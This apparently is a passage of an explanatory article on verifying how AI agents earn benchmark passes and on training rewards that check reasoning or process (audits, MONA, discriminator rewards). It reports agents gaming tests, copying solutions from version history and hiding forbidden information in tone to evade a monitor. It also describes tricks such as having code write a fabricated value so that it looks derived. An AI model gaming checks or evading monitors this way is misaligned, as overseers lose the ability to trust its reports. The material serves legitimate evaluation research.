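| Nobody could confirm the result by rerunning the grader | 11 |
| The run was gamed | 22 |
| Tracing the values gave no verdict | 9 |
| The agent made a false claim that concealed a real defect | 7 |
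| The score changed band across the repeated runs | 20 |

About a quarter of the passes, 22 of 84, were gamed by the study's definition. This means only that the records contain no computation that would account for the answer, or that the agent copied a value it was supposed to compute. In a clinical task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks by submitting a value that was already in the prompt. When it repeated the task five times, it scored full marks three times and zero twice. In other cases, a model could have remembered the right number or worked it out without running any code. The researchers checked all 63 gamed verdicts for two of the agents by hand and confirmed them all.

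The check usually misses an inserted answer when executed code writes it. Researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that the system had previously cleared. The system flagged 36 of 38 runs when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when executed code wrote it. An agent can therefore make a made-up number look derived by putting it in a one-line script and running it, which takes almost no extra effort. The tested agents had no known reason to do this, but agents trained against the check would have one.

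On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks. The main problem was instability, since 68 of the passes became failures in at least one repeated run. Many of the tasks require working code, so they have fewer answer values to fabricate or trace.

### An audit of 3,810 passing runs

The Scale AI audit, published in September 2026, covered more ways of earning a pass without doing the work. Luo and colleagues collected 3,810 runs that had received full credit on five benchmarks. A program scanned each run for warning signs, such as commands that read a project's version history or files that the grader uses. A language model then judged the run. A second model challenged the verdict by looking for violations in cleared runs and testing the evidence against the others. If the two disagreed, another model decided.

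The judges confirmed a violation only when they had evidence of a specific exploit, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. The hash with the invented constant met this standard, but the made-up gallery number did not. Two of the researchers also labeled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight runs they disagreed on, which were the hardest for people to classify.

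The largest differences between models were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents must make changes to real software projects. Most violations there involved finding the official solution in the project's version history. The table shows task counts and compares each company's models on matched sets of tasks.

| Model | Tasks passed | Confirmed violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
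| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

The last column makes the rise among OpenAI's models look less sudden. GPT-5.1 Codex already had many unearned passes, but the judges rarely found enough evidence to call them violations. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13%.

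The fall in violation rates among the newest models is large, but its cause is unclear. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute it to better alignment. They used existing runs, in which agents did not all have the same access to version histories and the internet, so a change in access might explain part of the fall. The newest models also passed fewer tasks. A model that stops copying a solution may fail the task, and failed tasks are not counted. This explains only a little of the fall for Claude, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% even on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. GPT-6 Astra had no observed violations, but its true rate could be as high as about 4%.

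The audit also tested repairs. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had read protected material in the version history, and a patch removed that access. The agent's old command failed when the researchers replayed it. But the patch had left a readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere on the system, and one of seven fresh attempts read the protected material. After the researchers deleted the copy, more fresh attempts produced one legitimate pass and no further access.

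Replaying an old exploit can show only that one route is closed. Fresh attempts also test other routes, but a few attempts can't rule out a rare route. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding another copy, eight independent attempts would all miss it 29% of the time.

Another task asked agents to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had found the finished description in different online repositories, so blocking one address would not have been enough, and the researchers cut off all internet access. Each model then had three attempts, and only Fable 5 passed, once. That pass was legitimate, so the task was still possible, but much harder than the original scores suggested. The evidence on repairs comes from only three tasks.

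### Doing the work again

An evaluator who doubts a record can repeat the work it describes. Rerunning a saved program can expose reported numbers that it never produced, and having an agent repeat the whole task can expose a lucky pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 12 of them every time. But a failed repeat is weak evidence of fraud, because honest agents are inconsistent too. Measurements of this inconsistency also vary. In one round of the *Trust Layer* study, Sonnet's score moved to a different band on 25% of 87 tasks, and in another round it did so on 46% of 50 tasks from the same set.

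Repetition often fails to catch staging, since repeating a useless step can give the same result. It can also reproduce a lucky result. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a program that would win simulated battles against other programs. GPT-5.6 Sol found that the program's own text determined the random numbers in each battle. It tried about thirty variations that did nothing except change those numbers, and kept the one with the best results. Rerunning the battles would give the same wins, so an evaluator would need to change the random numbers to see how good the program was.

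For the same reason, repetition can detect arranging only if the evaluator changes the conditions. This is difficult with people, because a student who has solved a problem once can't approach it fresh the next day. A hospital could instead repeat the lung cancer experiment on randomly chosen groups of its own patients, but it would not learn which individuals the wording had influenced.

### Random audits

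Most evaluators can't examine every run closely. They can examine a random sample and penalize any fakes they find, but rare audits require large penalties. Suppose the school examines one set of drafts in twenty, and an examination catches 90% of forgeries. The tutor's chance of getting caught is then 4.5%. In the earlier example, honest teaching yields 4 and an undetected forgery yields 9, so the tutor does better by forging unless the penalty exceeds about 101, or ten times the reward. If an examination also wrongly flags 10% of honest drafts, the necessary penalty rises to 115, and honest tutors are occasionally penalized too.

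Sampling is more powerful within a single piece of work. Suppose an agent claims to have read 240 files but has read only half. If the evaluator picks ten files at random and can find out whether the agent read each of them, the chance that the agent has read all ten is less than one in a thousand. The agent has to submit its report and a sealed log before the evaluator chooses the files, because otherwise it could read just those ten.

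An audit that checks whether the agent opened a file exposes a false claim to have opened it, but misses an agent that printed only one line from every file. An evaluator can detect both by planting mistakes in some of the files and seeing whether the agent reports them.

### Witnesses outside the agent's control

A witness, such as a teacher who questions the student the next morning, helps most when the agent can't influence what the witness sees. If each of two independent witnesses misses a fake 20% of the time, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if the second one just reads the first one's report, both still miss it 20% of the time.

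A witness's questions also limit what she can catch. If she phones a patient and asks only "Did you sign?", she will catch a forged signature. She has to ask about the risks if she wants to know whether the patient understood what she signed, and about what the assistant said if she wants to know whether it left something out.

| Method | Forging | Staging | Arranging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Catches later edits, but not entries that were false from the start | Only if the useless step is obvious from its content | Only if the log covers how someone set the conditions |
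| Signed photograph or video | Catches edits and unapproved signers | A depth check catches photographs of screens | No |
| Proof of learning | Catches crude forgeries | No | No |
| Tracing answer values | Catches most values without a source | Misses most made-up values that code wrote | No |
| Rerunning the work | Catches results that the work does not produce | Only if the evaluator removes or changes the step | Only if the evaluator varies the conditions |
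| Random audit | Catches a share of what a full examination would | The same | The same |
| Independent witness | Catches events that the witness knows did not happen | If the witness tests what the step achieved | If the witness knows the conditions and the alternatives |

Arranging is the hardest to catch, especially if the school lets the tutor choose the problems. A teacher could avoid judging the tutor's choices by watching the student work on a new problem of known difficulty. That would show whether she can now solve such a problem by herself, but not how she solved the earlier ones. A hospital has no equivalent test for consent, because a patient's free agreement today doesn't show that she agreed freely to last week's operation.

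## Does checking the history only move the cheating?

Each of these methods gives an optimizer something new to fake. If a school watches for edits instead of trusting drafts, a tutor that used to forge drafts can start dictating proofs. The *relocation claim* is the generalization that rewarding the right history only moves gaming from outcomes to the evidence of how they arose.

How much this matters depends on how much of the gaming moves. Suppose a system's reward depends only on right answers, and 40 of every 100 passes are unearned because the system copied the answer. Its developers add a reward for sound working and train it again. In the strong form of the claim, about 40 passes in 100 are still unearned, and the system now writes false working to go with the copied answers. The weak form is that some of the gaming moves and the rest stops. Unearned passes might fall to 15 in 100,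 but the developers have to do more checking and they reject some honest work by mistake.

To tell which form is right, someone has to count unearned passes of every kind before and after the training. Counting only copied answers that show no working would not help, because that number falls in both cases. The count also has to come from an evaluator that played no part in the reward, because a system that has learned to satisfy one evaluator will score well with that evaluator whether or not it now does the work. The developers also have to train the system against the new check long enough for it to find the check's weaknesses.

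### Why the gaming might simply move

The argument that checking the history only moves the cheating starts from the fact that the reward still depends on a record of that history, so each new check gives the optimizer something new to fake.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare gaming to undiscovered software flaws. Developers who tune their detectors to catch known tricks can become very good at catching those and still miss new ones.

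If the school uses a second AI system to grade the drafts, the tutor can aim at that system's verdict. The school might then use a third system to audit the second, but that audit is another record the tutor could learn to fake, and so on for each added checker. Retraining the grader alongside the tutor doesn't necessarily help, because the two can converge on shared blind spots. The survey's remedy is to keep bringing in human judgments from outside the loop, or to train the grader specifically against the tutor's latest tricks.

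Extra checks also make honest work less rewarding. Under the tutor's original rules, the reward is 10, teaching costs 6 and forging costs 1. If one check catches 30% of forgeries and wrongly rejects 10% of honest drafts, teaching yields 3 and forging yields 6. With five such checks, all independent, only 59% of honest drafts pass, so teaching yields about −0.1. Forgeries pass 17% of the time and still yield 0.7. Each added check makes forging less profitable, but forging still yields more than teaching however many of the five the school uses.

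None of this shows that checking the history always just moves the cheating. The series of checks can end with one that is harder to fool than to satisfy honestly. The five checks failed only because each was too weak to justify the burden it put on honest work.

### When honest work is the cheapest way to score

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when such a check exists. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator can't see the effort, only the scores it raises, and has to choose a rule that combines those scores into a grade.

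Their example is a course with a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy homework answers from the internet, or study, which helps with both. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds only 2 points to each. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the grade, assuming scores rise in proportion to effort. The last column adds an option that is not in their example, a tool that fakes both the test and the homework at once.

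| The grade depends on | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | Faking both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The homework only | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both equally | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Without the tool, studying is the best use of the student's time if the teacher counts both equally. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds has the same effect.

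The general test is whether the student can get the same scores in less time without studying. To match one hour of studying, she needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total, so studying is faster. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, matching it would take 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of an hour. She could then match any amount of studying in less time, and no grading rule that rewards higher scores could make her study.

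Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this test is exact in their model. If no swap takes less effort, a weighted sum of the scores can make the desired effort a best choice. If one does, even a more complicated rule fails as long as it never penalizes a higher score.

This is a counterexample to the strong form of the relocation claim. The student does better by cheating when the grade depends on the test alone, but by studying when the grade also counts the homework, even though she could fake either one. Grading a finished proof together with the record of how she wrote it could work the same way. Faking both may even take more work than faking each separately, because the drafts have to lead to the proof.

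The last column shows how this can fail. The tool adds 3 points to both scores, so it replaces an hour of studying with 2/3 of an hour however the scores are weighted. A second record helps only if faking it takes real extra effort, and an AI tutor that can write a proof can probably write the drafts too with almost no extra effort.

### What the designer has to know

The teacher in this example knows how much each activity adds to each score and which activity counts as learning. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) argue that the need for this kind of knowledge is unavoidable. They call a person's response to a rule *improvement* if it raises the quality the evaluator cares about, and *gaming* if it raises only the predicted quality.

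In their example, a software company favors job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. But if good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants can add contributions without getting better. The company's data could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

They proved a general version of this point. Suppose a procedure could always find a rule that encourages improvement, or report that none exists. To learn whether A causes B or B causes A, we could use it to look for a rule that raises B among people who can easily change only A. The procedure would find a rule if A causes B, and report that none exists if B causes A, because changing A would then have no effect on B. Running it once for each pair of linked variables would reveal the direction of every link,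 which passive observation generally can't do. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as working out causes. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

It might seem to follow that rewarding drafts is hopeless, since drafts result from a student's thinking and do not cause it. But Miller and colleagues show that a reward for a mere effect can still encourage real work. Let a be the extra real work someone does and b the improvement in the record, with a reward of b and a cost of

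½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²).

If C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, the best choice of a is −C₁₂. Take C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.5, so that real work makes the record easier to produce. Improving the record alone yields at most 0.4 after costs. Also doing half a unit of real work raises the maximum to 0.5, so the reward for drafts produces some thinking. If C₁₂ is +0.5, perhaps because polishing drafts takes time away from thinking, the same reward makes the person do half a unit less real work than they would without it.

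The school therefore has to keep finding out how its students and tutors produce drafts, because a better tutor changes how hard drafts are to produce. Miller and colleagues say their theorem doesn't make this impossible, since experiments can reveal causes that observation can't.

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that calling an observed feature causal or non-causal can be meaningless, because people change it through actions that nobody observes. A draft can improve because the student understood more or because someone dictated it. This makes the designer's problem harder, since knowing what a draft usually indicates doesn't show why this one improved. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) combines desired effort with causal diagrams and finds that a suitable rule can be hard to compute even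 with complete information.

### Cheating as the honest option gets more expensive

In these models, agents respond to costs. Gerson and Aditya tested that assumption on GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in a two-week project that involved no training. The AI systems played chess, or a version of tic-tac-toe on a larger board, against a strong computer opponent. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 10 points and a draw or loss subtracted 1. A system could tamper with the game to win, or buy a hint giving the best next move. Gerson and Aditya varied the price of the hint and ran each system 20 times at each price.

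All three models took hints more often when the point deduction for a hint was small, and cheated more as the deduction grew. At a deduction of 11 points, winning with a hint is no better than losing, and the models almost never took one. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, often took the hint even at 11 points, so they did not seem to be considering the deduction at all.

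The researchers judged whether a model had cheated from its actions rather than its points, so their measure was independent of the score the model was pursuing. But they measured the ratio of hints to hacks, and left out runs with neither. They also don't know why the models ever gave up points for a hint, since a player that cared only about points would cheat every time. The models may have had some reluctance to cheat that a large enough point penalty for hints could overcome.

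The result supports one part of the argument that checking the history does more than move the cheating. If developers make honest work easier, capable models may cheat less even when the check stays the same. But the result doesn't show what checking the history would do, since the game had no such check.

### Rubrics for sound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward that checked its reasoning. They first looked at correct answers that the written solutions did not justify. In one example, a model asked to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation failed twice, then suddenly tried the correct pair, confirmed that it worked for n = 1, and declared it the only solution. They call such a leap a *miracle step*.

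The model may have remembered the answer. When it had to answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. This is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it.

For the new reward, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each training problem and used it to score sample solutions. The researchers trained a smaller model to reproduce those scores, then used its scores as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen with a reward based only on final answers.

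On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, verified success was 26.7% for the answer-trained model and 62.6% for the rubric-trained one. A problem counted as a success if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that passed inspection, so a model could score well even if most of its solutions were unsound.

The kinds of error also changed:

| Type of unsound reasoning | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
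|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Ignored conditions, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The researchers attribute the last increase to longer solutions, which give the model more chances to slip. This is reasonable, and such slips are less serious than a missing derivation.

The main weakness is that the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores that trained the reward, and then judged the verified success. A model that had learned only to write in a way Gemini scores highly would also have improved on that measure.

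Mang and colleagues provide two checks that depend less on Gemini. First, the rubric-trained model got more final answers right on all four sets of problems, although its reward did not check final answers directly. Second, people reviewed a sample of right answers from each model and judged the reasoning sound in 304 of 457 (67%) from the rubric-trained model and 251 of 403 (62%) from the answer-trained one. That difference could be due to chance. Few of the sampled answers came from AIME, so the sample is too small to show whether the improvement was larger there.

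The human labels make it unlikely that Gemini was too lenient with the rubric-trained model. Gemini accepted 1 of that model's 153 unsound solutions and 8 of the other model's 152. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a reward for reasoning can produce more right answers, but weaker evidence that it makes the reasoning behind them much sounder.

It also doesn't rule out later gaming. About 18% of the correct answers that the reward model gave full marks still had unsound reasoning, and training lasted only 200 steps. In the step-grader experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, some of the worst failures came after step 200.

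### Learning what honest work looks like

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a check that changes during training. They trained a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the first model's outputs from demonstrations. If an output passes the ordinary test, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration. Otherwise its reward is zero.

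They tested this on arithmetic puzzles with a deliberate loophole. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then submit its solution with a file of tests. The reward runs the solution against the submitted tests, so the model can pass by rewriting them. With the ordinary reward, it cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the discriminator, it cheated in about 1%, and its true success rate rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model whose reward used the original tests.

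Those original tests also measured success, so the evaluator was independent of the reward. Nearly all the cheating detectable with the original tests stopped, and most of the lost accuracy returned. This is strong evidence against the claim that nothing is ever gained.

The discriminator seems to have worked by adapting. Cheating rose briefly around training step 30, then fell almost to zero. The researchers think that once the trick became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as the model's work. It also mattered that they multiplied the discriminator's score by the test result, because when they added the two instead, a model that cheated could still get the reward for passing.

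The researchers used human demonstrations for two other tasks, fixing bugs and writing stories. The puzzle demonstrations came from the AI model o4-mini, and 10% of them contained the cheat. A perfect discriminator would allow cheating at about the rate found in the demonstrations, so the observed cheating rate of 1% is lower than the method guarantees.

A larger limitation is that the discriminator received only the submitted files, not the model's reasoning. Rewritten tests are visible in those files, but a copied solution could look exactly like one the model worked out, so the discriminator would have no basis for penalizing it.

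The method could make the forgery worse if a tutor is forging drafts. It derives from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce outputs that another can't distinguish from real examples. If the school trained its tutor to produce drafts that a discriminator classifies as a student's, the tutor would learn to forge them more convincingly. The method is better suited to cheating that leaves a visible trace than to false records.

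### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed how the reward affects training. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that follow it, MONA credits it only with its own reward, which is

r = r_I + r_A.

Here r_I is any immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be, made without seeing the result. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful.

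Suppose the tutor secretly swaps the school's problem for an easy one and the student then solves it. The swap earns no reward at the time, but ordinary training credits it with the reward of 10 that follows. Under MONA, the swap earns only the overseer's approval. If the overseer sees the swap and disapproves, the tutor has no incentive to make it. If the overseer doesn't notice the swap, it earns no special approval, so training still doesn't favor it.

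The method is interesting for checks on history because it can prevent gaming that nobody detects, if the gaming needs at least two steps and the first step looks no better to the overseer than an honest one.

The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model earned a reward for writing correct tests for a program, and then another for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Those tests weren't used in the reward, so the higher scores reflect better programs.

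A second task had an explicitly history-sensitive goal, which was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

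The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than should have been possible without the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably, but for an English applicant with identical finances it stressed how little income was left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's hardly changed. The MONA-trained model did about as well as was possible without the nationality. Because this test changed the suspected cause directly, it didn't depend on the monitor's assessment of the record.

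The monitor failed to stop the cheating, but it probably did not cause the concealment, even though the forbidden information seemed to move from plain words into tone. The model already tended not to mention nationality before training. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it favored mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan if its early steps look pointless to the overseer. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA also requires someone to provide the approval. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

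It doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognized the expected tests and returned the stored answers. Shorter steps make such tricks easier to spot, but someone has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its choices can make the rater easier to influence.

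An agent can therefore still fake a single approved step. For example, if an overseer approves any command that opens every file under review, the agent can print one line from each file. This earns approval immediately, so the trick doesn't depend on a later step. Similarly, a tutor could dictate a proof to a student and describe this as guiding the student through it.

If the overseer checks whether a step improved the review before approving it, as in the earlier tests that deleted a step or planted a mistake, approval depends on the outcome. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent again learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. Developers can still test what a step contributed in an occasional audit, but using the results for approval risks restoring the incentive that MONA removes.
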